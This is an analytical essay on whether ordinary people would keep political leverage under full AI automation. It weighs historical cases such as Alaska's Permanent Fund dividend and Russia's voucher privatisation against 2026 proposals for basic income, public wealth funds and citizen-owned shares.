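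Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on transfers or investments but lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they also struggle to meet basic needs. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment but might hasten relative disempowerment, because a government that supplies everyone's income gains economic leverage over them.

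The argument has a gap, because a vote doesn't depend on having a job. Drago and Laine accept that elites have a second reason to care about people, which is that people can threaten their hold on power by voting or by revolt. If elections still decide who governs, a politician who ignores recipients will lose to one who doesn't. Drago and Laine accept this too, and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the outcome they fear. In a democracy, concessions would end only if votes also stopped deciding who governs or what governments do.

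### Payments to people whom elites don't need

Existing welfare states are a problem for the claim that elites concede only what they must. Nearly every rich country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers value little, especially old people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely.

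Trammell and Ho describe how rich people might keep the payments going by policing one another. If one of them evades tax, the others' taxes pay for the officials and courts that force the evader to pay. Each keeps paying because the same would happen to anyone who stopped. Recipients have no part in this arrangement, so they could do nothing if the rich renegotiated it, which Trammell and Ho acknowledge could happen. A small group of rich people could do that more easily than a large one. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think full automation would probably make wealth ever more unequal.

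Today's welfare states are also weaker evidence than they look, because pensioners now have working relatives who support them, and recipients in an economy without work would not.

Another objection is that elites are divided and bound by law. A company that wants to avoid tax has to deal with a finance ministry that needs revenue, competitors who would have to pay more, and judges. Some elites may also side with recipients to win supporters, as Roman politicians did when they competed to offer cheap grain. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people now write, interpret and enforce the law, but AI could take over much of this work and make the law too complex for ordinary citizens to use.

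Owners would still want courts to settle their disputes with each other, so the law would probably survive in some form. But it might not protect recipients, just as it didn't protect Nestor when he lost his pension.

Abundance could make it cheap to support the population. If output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, paying everyone today's average income would cost only a tenth of output. Elites might pay that much out of kindness or habit, or to avoid trouble. In another essay in the series, Drago and Laine agree that abundance would help, but they point out that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural limit. A government that spent a tenth of output on its people could fall behind a rival that spent that share on AI and weapons.

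That reply holds only if competition is very intense. Rich countries now spend far more on social programmes than on their armed forces, and this has not let their rivals overtake them. However, some of this spending makes workers healthier and better educated, which would no longer help a state that didn't need workers.

Abundance may also be uneven. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could make entertainment very cheap while AI's owners outbid other people for land, energy and raw materials. A payment that rose with average prices might then buy less food and housing each year. Even if the payment remained generous, the low cost of providing it would only make elites less likely to want to cut it, and would not give recipients a say over anything else.

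### Whether democracy came from elites' need for people

The second step of the argument concerns why elites shared power in the past. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews theories about why democracies arose and lasted, and finds three main reasons. Growth reduced inequality and made wealth easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from voters' taxes. Governments needed willing men for mass armies. Employers needed educated workers, who could then bargain for more.

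Once democracies existed, they had other advantages. A study von Knebel cites found that income per head rose by about 20 percent after countries democratised. Democracies also won more of their wars and handled information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union. Von Knebel thinks AI threatens nearly all of these advantages. An autocrat with machine soldiers would need fewer recruits, and one with good enough AI could process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

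The point about movable wealth carries over less clearly. Von Knebel suggests that AI wealth may resemble oil wealth, because a few people own it and it is hard to move. Its owners would then have more reason to resist democracy, since they could not escape the taxes voters chose. But voters who still had power would also find such wealth easier to tax.

The review gives little weight to revolt. Von Knebel considers it unlikely that fear of losing power was the main force behind democracy, largely because countries where many citizens own guns aren't more democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test, because unarmed crowds have brought down governments. Aidt and colleagues also found that threats of revolution led to reform. If they are right, the threat of revolt won many people the vote, and their descendants could still have that leverage without jobs.

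Von Knebel also mostly leaves out other influences, such as democratic neighbours and a long experience of political pluralism, because they seem less central and harder to change. A review that focuses on what elites gained from democracy will tend to predict that democracy ends when those gains do. But habit and law may also have helped sustain democracy, for example after Britain and the United States ended conscription.

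### How the pessimists use oil states

Drago and Laine rely heavily on evidence from oil and mining states. They write that such countries do worse than more diverse economies at improving ordinary people's lives, and that in many cases everyone outside a small elite ends up in abject poverty. This is true of Equatorial Guinea but not of much of the Gulf. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar, for example, live well.

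Drago and Laine's main example of poverty is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where almost three-quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals bring in no revenue until someone mines them, and the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, attributes the poverty to war, upheaval and authoritarian rule. Congo is therefore weak evidence about a state that has plenty of money and no need for its people.

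The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers of oil-rich states provide for their people when they face a credible threat of revolt.

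This supports Drago and Laine's view that rulers respond to incentives, but it undermines their prediction of poverty. A ruler who needs no taxpayers may still pay people generously to keep the peace. Von Knebel even suggests that autocracies that provide for their citizens as the Gulf states do could become the most stable kind, since they would also be popular. Kulveit and colleagues use the oil states more carefully, as evidence that governments that don't need taxes become less responsive, and the history of Kuwait's parliament fits that claim well.

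The Gulf could still be too hopeful a model. Gulf rulers have a reason to develop their people's skills because oil will run out, but AI gives rulers no such reason because it does not run out. Gulf rulers also still staff much of their police, army and ministries with citizens, so they need those citizens' loyalty. A government with automated forces would not have to buy that loyalty. Drago and Laine make a similar point about Oman. They expect rulers with advanced AI to detect almost every threat early and to defeat armed risings with cheap drones, so the fear that once made rulers generous would fade.

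### Police and soldiers who can refuse

Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers fired on crowds one day, and some of the same men mutinied the next morning. Much of the garrison joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the troops moved slowly and avoided using force. 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within about three hours of the declaration.

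One officer's refusal is seldom enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, but other officers took over, and troops killed at least hundreds of people. Justinian's soldiers massacred the Nika crowd, and Iran's security forces shot demonstrators in 2019 and 2026. Soldiers' consciences have never been reliable protection, but a ruler who cannot be sure of his troops has a reason to make concessions before he has to test their loyalty.

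Soldiers may hesitate to act against a crowd because they have relatives in it, fear a trial if the government falls, or are angry about the same prices as the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. An automated force would remove both limits unless someone designed it to refuse certain orders.

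Surveillance has needed many people too. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people, and people had to read their reports, which AI can do. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum essay, cites a 2019 Carnegie Endowment index that found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including facial recognition in 64. It also cites American government tests showing that between 2014 and 2018 software became about twenty times better at finding matching photographs.

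A government that can identify organisers early may never face a crowd. It could arrest them, or pay them and ignore everyone else, much as Narses bribed some of the Blues in the Hippodrome. Better information could also lead a ruler to give way sooner. The Saudi king restored state employees' allowances although hardly anyone had protested. But such concessions last only while the ruler thinks discontent is dangerous.

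Acemoglu's revolt model assumes that revolts always succeed. In the example where the poor have no wages and a revolt destroys 40 percent of the economy, the rich therefore have to pay each poor person 66.7 to prevent one. If nine in ten revolts failed and left the rebels with nothing, a revolt would be worth a tenth as much on average, and a payment of 6.7 would be enough. The poor would then receive only 6 percent of output.

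If force also became cheap, they might not get even that. In that example, the rich would rather use force than pay 6.7 each if force cost them less than 6 percent of their income.

Automated force would weaken votes as well as riots. Venezuelans voted against their president in 2024, but the soldiers and officials under him did not respect the count. In South Korea, parliament's vote mattered partly because the troops did not stop it. If a future president controlled machines that would clear the chamber on command, an elected majority's power would depend on whether that president was willing to obey the law.

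Rulers might not gain such complete control. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that autonomous forces would still need maintenance, supplies and organisation. The people who provide these could refuse to work. But there would be far fewer of them than in a conscript army, and a ruler could choose them for loyalty and pay them well. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would shrink to the people who run the machines.

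Those people would also be a danger to the ruler. Von Knebel thinks a military advantage from AI could make coups less likely. But a coup could also become easier, because an officer who gained control of the system would not have to persuade any soldiers. Elites who feared this might divide control among the government, parliament and courts, or insist on machines that refuse unlawful orders. Ordinary people would benefit from such rules even though elites made them to protect themselves. The rules would last only as long as nobody could secretly change the software or quickly replace the machines.

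Citizens might also get powerful weapons. Drago and Laine draw on research finding that bronze was so scarce that a small elite armed with it could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of men, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Large AI systems resemble bronze because they need expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Cheap drones may be more like iron, and von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will reach groups outside government within two decades. Citizens could then threaten elites again, but so could criminals and terrorists, and a frightened public might support more surveillance.

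AI could also help people organise. Drago and Laine take this possibility seriously but expect AI to replace workers before the necessary tools and institutions are ready. They may be right, although nobody has good evidence on the timing. Automated police and armies would probably weaken people's leverage more than automated offices and factories would, because they affect what crowds can do and whether election losers have to accept the result.

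### What past populations had and AI would remove

The table lists the sources of leverage that some populations in the historical cases had over elites. The last row gives the likely effect of the full AI scenario on each source.

| Population | Labour or taxes | Military service | Votes that counted | Crowds that were hard to suppress | Allies among elites | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
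| Romans under the emperors | Some | Little | No | Yes | Sometimes | Kept the grain, lost elections |
| Constantinople after 618 | Yes | In emergencies | No | Yes | Often | Lost free bread, could still bring down emperors |
| Samurai in the 1870s | Little | No longer | No | No | Some | Lost their stipends |
| Bannermen after 1911 | Little | Briefly | No | No | Few | Lost their stipends |
| Lakota in 1876–77 | No | No | No | Not once disarmed | Few | Kept rations, lost land |
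| Kuwaiti citizens since 2024 | Some | Some | No longer | Untested | Few | Kept most benefits, lost parliament |
| Migrants in the Gulf | Yes | No | No | No | Few | Won few concessions and no say |
| American pensioners | Some | No | Yes | Seldom needed | Yes | Kept the vote and most of their benefits |
| American families on welfare in 1996 | Some | No | Few voted | No | Some | Lost the entitlement, kept the vote |
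| **Would AI remove it?** | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Probably | Not necessarily | |

The table's entries are rough judgements and over-represent well-known losers, but they help separate two possible futures. If AI removed only the leverage that comes from labour, taxes and military service, a population like the Roman crowd would lose relatively little, because the crowd's influence came mainly from the threat of riot. If AI also made crowds easy to suppress, that population's position would look much more like that of the Lakota after they lost their weapons.

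The position of Gulf migrants suggests that usefulness alone does not give a population political leverage. Kuwaiti citizens, by contrast, have kept most of their benefits without a parliament, though only for two years so far.

American pensioners are the most encouraging case, but they have allies who work and a government that still needs taxpayers. No population in the table had votes that counted as its only source of leverage, which is the position most people would be in if AI replaced workers and democracy survived.

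### While people still vote and work

People will have much more leverage before full automation than after it. Until then, they can strike, pay or withhold taxes, and remove a government. Hall thinks voters would react strongly to large job losses. He predicts this reaction will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI.

He chose that threshold partly from past elections, in which each extra point of unemployment cost the president's party about one point of its vote. Two points would have been enough to change the result in 2024. The reaction could also spread well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy by what happens to people like themselves. Hall warns that these estimates come from ordinary recessions, when output falls along with employment. Voters might respond differently in a boom that left them out.

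The congressional elections of November 2026 were an early test. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that groups that had spent heavily to elect supporters of rapid AI development had little success. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres.

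AI's effect on the national result is harder to judge. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of writing had records favourable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally favour data centres, so most of those who lost would have had such records whatever caused their defeat. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that a Republican pollster found only 1 percent of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any issue. The same voters ranked AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

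Some backlash therefore came before the job losses that Hall expected to cause it, though much of it concerned buildings near people's homes. The local votes also matter because AI needs land, electricity and planning permission, and people can withhold planning permission whether or not they have jobs. This gives them leverage similar to a strike, as long as companies still have more to build and governments respect the votes. Companies can also build elsewhere, so a town has less leverage than a country.

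Hall argues that people usually have to force a new social settlement on elites, and that AI companies' own offers of public wealth funds and shorter working weeks will not be enough. His example is the New Deal, which President Roosevelt's advisers designed under pressure from strikes and mass movements. One of these movements, the Townsend movement, demanded pensions for old people, so people outside the labour force added to the pressure, but they had the help of workers who could stop production.

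By Hall's account, the adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century, and factory owners came to need workers more during much of that time. With AI, workers' position may instead weaken over time. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first, as machines make the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. People's bargaining position could look strong until shortly before they lost it, so they would have little warning that they should use it.

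Anything the population won would also have to last after elites stopped fearing strikes and elections. This is the commitment problem from the revolt model, except that the population might never again be able to threaten elites.

Much would depend on which jobs AI replaced first. If it replaced office and factory workers long before soldiers, people without jobs could still vote, and the government could not be sure of its troops. They might have decades to secure their position. If governments automated their police and armies first, elections could lose that protection while most people still had jobs.

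## Which forms of payment or ownership would leave people with leverage

If AI removes the leverage people get from working, they might keep some by owning the machines that replace them. An owner may be able to vote out a company's managers, sell its shares or switch off its machines. In 2026, AI companies and politicians proposed several forms of public ownership and also proposed cash payments.

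### From gifts to kill switches

Trammell and Ho rank these proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the companies, machines and other assets that produce income. The table follows their order, from least control to most.

| Proposal | What citizens could withhold, and from whom | How a government could take that power away |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy: rich owners give money voluntarily | Nothing | There is nothing to take, and donors can stop at any time |
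| Universal basic income (UBI): the state pays everyone cash | Votes, from politicians | Ignore or abolish elections |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and pays out the returns | Votes, from the politicians who oversee the fund | Ignore elections, or spend the returns on something else |
| Universal basic capital (UBC): each citizen owns income-earning assets | Shareholder votes and savings, from company managers | Tax or seize the shares, or let companies dilute them |
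| UBC with kill switches | The machines' work, from everyone who relies on it | Disable the switches or replace the machines |

People who receive a UBI have less leverage as customers than it might seem. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argues that AI companies will need a public with enough money to buy their products (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). But if a company pays $100 in tax and recipients spend that $100 on its products, the company gets its money back but has given the products away, so it would be better off without the tax or the customers.

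A wealth fund has an advantage over a tax because it receives dividends wherever a company moves. It can also vote as one large shareholder. But the government controls the money, and a government with a large enough fund would need taxpayers as little as an oil state does. Norway has avoided this problem with its oil fund, but it still depends on taxes and was a strong democracy before it had the fund.

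Under UBC, citizens receive their dividends directly from companies. How much control they have depends on the kind of share, since non-voting shares give them only income. Trammell and Ho suggest that small shareholders could also have a veto over some company decisions. But millions of people with a few shares each would find it hard to act together, so a democratically run fund might give them more control in practice.

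Citizens would regain something like the power to strike if each owned valuable equipment with a kill switch, a device to redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly. One angry owner might cut off a hospital's power. A rule that machines stop only when most of their owners agree would reduce this danger, but people would then have to organise. The threat would also be weak if elites had plenty of other machines.

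The government could instead pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for handing out the assets directly:

- People may save too little, because they are used to earning wages and trusting the state.
- A large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.
- Widespread ownership may protect everyone, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect the owners' neighbours.

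The point about protecting everyone matters most for leverage. Someone who sells their shares gets cash and gives up only a tiny part of the public's power over companies, so everyone may sell, even if they would all be safer if nobody did.

### Who proposes what

In April 2026, Elon Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (The Washington Times, 2026). He argued that AI would produce so many goods that the payments would not cause inflation. In September he told reporters at the White House that everyone could have better medical care than he does. One of them replied, "Not if they haven't got a job," according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). A later government could still cut the payments Musk proposed, however high they were.

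Knight reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and prefers public wealth funds or a share of computing power for everyone. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Altman has also suggested a yearly tax on large companies, paid in shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and a public fund kept them all, the fund would own 22 percent of each company after ten years and about half after 27.

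His company's policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), is less specific. It proposes a Public Wealth Fund that could pay its returns directly to citizens, but it leaves the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". In July, the company had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

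A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make large AI companies transfer 50 percent of their equity to a public fund, which would get voting rights and seats on their boards. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would pay money to the public as it grew. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies might challenge the law's constitutionality. President Trump also discussed government stakes with the industry but had released no details by July.

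Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes AI as "a public resource" whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations. On that basis, even people who had never earned a wage could claim a share of that value.

Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent unemployment, it would expand the investment accounts that the federal government already gives children, first to young adults and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. These accounts could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic wants to start before job losses are visible, because the investments need time to grow. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, it would consider UBI, wealth funds and other shared ownership, but it does not yet advocate any of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a UBI funded by taxes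 on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could become necessary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

Anthropic would let people spend the money in these accounts on retraining or moving house. That would help someone between jobs, but a person who retrained twice and still found no work could end up with an empty account and no shareholder votes.

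### What the critics say

Critics doubt that AI companies could pay for all this. An article in Prospect argues that replacing even a small part of American workers' earnings, which were almost $12 trillion in 2024, would cost more than an AI boom brings in. The companies' current value supports the objection. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June 2026, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). At a 5 percent annual return, a 50 percent stake would pay each American about $60 a year, and a 5 percent stake would pay about $6.

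These sums would grow if AI took over most work, because money that now goes to wages would become profit. The money to support everyone would then exist, but the government would have to get it from the owners.

Another objection, made in QOSHE's opinion piece *Congress should create a public AI wealth fund*, is that UBI would weaken workers' bargaining power and create new social and fiscal dependencies. This is doubtful while people have jobs, since a guaranteed income also lets them refuse bad ones. The argument is stronger for a world with few jobs. But a public fund would also leave people depending on the government, unless they owned the shares themselves.

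A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would lose value if those companies became unprofitable and their share prices fell, a risk raised in Fortune (2026). People living on its dividends would lose income when the government was also short of tax revenue and least able to help. Investing in many industries would reduce this risk.

Prospect also suggests that AI companies may support a fund to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". A government that owned half of an AI company would have a reason to protect the company's profits, and so would citizens who lived on the dividends, even if the company's products were helping to weaken their votes.

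### Taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and many customers pay by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose researching a tax on these sales. The tax would apply only to final use, so a company that bought AI to supply another business would not pay it. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, which would give countries without AI companies some of the revenue.

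An AI company could cheat by misreporting its tokens, since outsiders cannot see everything a model does. Irwin and colleagues would therefore have the cloud companies that run the models check the counts. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and full inspections of the model would be the last resort. Irwin and colleagues have not worked out how to tax people who run models on their own machines.

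They want governments to pass such a tax soon, before revenue from AI removes their reason to look after citizens. They wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

A later government can repeal a tax on AI tokens. The tax would also give governments revenue from AI, which supposedly leads them to neglect people. Passing it early would give citizens more leverage if the money bought something harder to take back, such as shares in their own names.

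### A payment compared with shares

Suppose Ana receives $20,000 a year from the government. Ben and Carla each own 1,000 shares in an AI company. Each share pays $20 a year, so they also get $20,000. Ben can sell his shares for $400 each, but the law forbids Carla from selling hers. The table shows what each person would receive per year after different events, each starting from this position.

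| Event | Ana: fixed payment | Ben: shares he can sell | Carla: shares she cannot sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The government halves payments | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The company doubles its shares and gives the new ones to insiders | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Profits rise tenfold, then the company doubles its shares | $20,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
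| Ben sells 800 shares, then the company doubles its shares | $20,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

A company can reduce citizens' dividends and voting power without announcing a cut by issuing new shares to others, which is called dilution. If citizens together hold 60 percent of the shares and the company doubles the number of shares, their stake falls to 30 percent. They then receive half as much of the same profit and can no longer choose the board on their own.

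Ben can avoid the loss by selling before the news gets out. Afterwards the price would fall to about $200, so only well-informed shareholders would benefit from being able to sell. Carla cannot sell, and managers have less reason to worry about a shareholder who can't leave. But Ben can also lose his income by selling at a bad time. If he needs money when the price is $100, he gets $80,000 for his 800 shares and gives up $16,000 a year for good.

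The government could also cut Ben's and Carla's income by taxing dividends. A 50 percent tax would leave each with $10,000, the same amount Ana had after her cut. But rich shareholders would have to pay the tax too, so they would probably fight it. Citizens would lose these allies if they held a special kind of share that the government could tax separately, so they would be safer with the same shares as the founders. They would also be safer with a right to buy new shares in proportion to what they already own.

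### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents from a public fund since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income into the Permanent Fund, which invests around the world. The legislature cannot spend these deposits, but it can spend the fund's earnings. Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to get part of the earnings as an equal yearly dividend, so that they would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it.

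His plan worked for more than thirty years. The law set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years, and the state paid it to nearly everyone who had lived there for a full year, including children. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could use some of the earnings for public services, and 83 percent said no.

Oil prices then collapsed and left a budget gap of more than $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled Alaskans to the full amount without a yearly vote. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, because the state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment exempted deposits into the fund but not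 dividends. The legislature therefore decides the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

Voters reacted the following year by electing Mike Dunleavy, who promised to pay the full dividend and return what people had lost, but he could not make the legislature do so. A 2018 law limited how much the state could take from the fund each year but did not divide the money between dividends and public services, so the two have competed for it ever since. High oil prices helped raise the payment to $3,284 in 2022. By 2025 it was back to $1,000, from a fund of over $89 billion, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*. The old formula, still in law, would have paid more than $3,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that bought more than three times as much then.

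The cut to Alaska's dividend took a larger share of income from poorer families. If the dividend falls by $1,000, a family of five loses $5,000, which is 25 percent of a $20,000 income but 2.5 percent of a $200,000 income. An income tax would have taken more from high earners, but Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, and in 2017 the state senate rejected a plan to bring one back.

Alaskans have preserved the Permanent Fund much better than its dividend. The state constitution protects the invested money, but the size of the dividend depends on politics each year. Alaskans still have honest elections, and many would rather have schools and no income tax than a larger dividend, so the case is a poor guide to how badly elites might treat people who can't vote. It does show that a public fund can keep growing while the public gets less from it.

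### Russia's vouchers

Russia gave people ownership instead. From October 1992 its government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, about a month's average wage. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it in an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars. He and his colleagues wanted to quickly create millions of owners who would resist a return to communism.

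Prices in Russia rose about 25-fold in 1992, and many people needed cash. They sold their vouchers, often for less than $20, much as poor samurai had sold their bonds. Others handed theirs to investment funds, many of which failed or disappeared with the vouchers. Russia had no working stock market, and few people could judge what a steelworks was worth.

Most large companies also chose a scheme that let their workers and managers buy 51 percent of the shares at very low prices. By mid-1994 the government had privatised some 15,000 medium and large companies, and workers and managers owned about two-thirds of the average company. Workers were the larger group, but managers could threaten to fire anyone who sold to an outsider or voted against them. Managers bought many of the workers' shares over the next few years.

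Outside shareholders were no safer. Companies often kept their own lists of owners, and in 1994 an aluminium smelter in Krasnoyarsk erased an investor's stake of about 20 percent from its list. Other companies issued new shares to their managers' friends.

The vouchers explain only part of Russia's concentrated ownership, because the best-known fortunes came partly from a separate scheme. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged large stakes in its most valuable oil and metal companies. When it did not repay the loans, the banks auctioned the stakes, mostly to their own associates.

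A ban on sales would have kept more Russians as shareholders, but it would not have stopped managers from diluting their shares or selling a company's output cheaply to their own firms. A rich country today could avoid some of these problems by putting the shares in diversified accounts with an independent record of owners. The country would find it harder to stop people from selling their shares if they had no wages and urgently needed money.

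### Shares that nobody can sell

Alaska Natives received shares that they could not sell. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by giving 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new Native corporations, and some 80,000 people became shareholders. The ban on sales was due to end in 1991. Many feared that poor shareholders would sell and outsiders would then take the land, so Congress extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

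The Native corporations still own most of that land, and a ban on sales kept the owners in place. But several corporations made bad investments and came close to bankruptcy in the 1980s, and dividends vary greatly from one corporation to another.

Alaska Natives also had leverage when they made this deal. The federal government had frozen transfers of public land until their land claims were settled, and oil companies wanted to build a pipeline across that land. The settlement has lasted long after the companies built the pipeline, but Alaska Natives have also had access to courts during that time.

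### When elites control the courts and armed force

Shares are worth little if nobody will make a company pay its owners, and a citizen with 1,000 shares is unlikely to be better protected than a major shareholder. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had acquired the oil company Yukos through the auctions of 1995, was Russia's richest man in 2003 and was funding opposition parties. Police arrested him that October. The government then demanded billions of dollars in back taxes and sold the company's main oil fields, which soon went to the state company Rosneft. Other shareholders lost nearly everything too. In 2014 an international tribunal ordered Russia to pay the former majority owners $50 billion, but it has not paid.

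A government can protect its rich supporters' property and still take other people's. Russian courts kept settling ordinary business disputes after helping dismantle the oil company Yukos. The Lakota lost the Black Hills while American courts protected the property of nearby settlers.

Keeping assets abroad would help a little, because a foreign court might refuse to hand them over, but the government could still imprison the owner until they signed the shares away. Kill switches would let owners stop their machines without a court's help, but the switches would need protection from anyone who came to seize them. Human police officers would struggle to arrest millions of owners who all stopped their machines on the same day, though automated police might be able to do it.

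A cut is harder to hide when people own shares. Inflation quietly reduced the real value of Iran's cash payments, but taking shares from millions of people requires a tax, a new law or an obvious fraud, and any of these would give them all a reason to protest at once.

Shareholders could also act before a government controlled enough machines to ignore them. If citizens owned most of an AI company's voting shares, they could elect a board that refused to sell the government automated police without safeguards against unlawful orders. A UBI would give citizens no vote in the company, and a public fund would give the vote to officials of the government that wanted to buy the machines.
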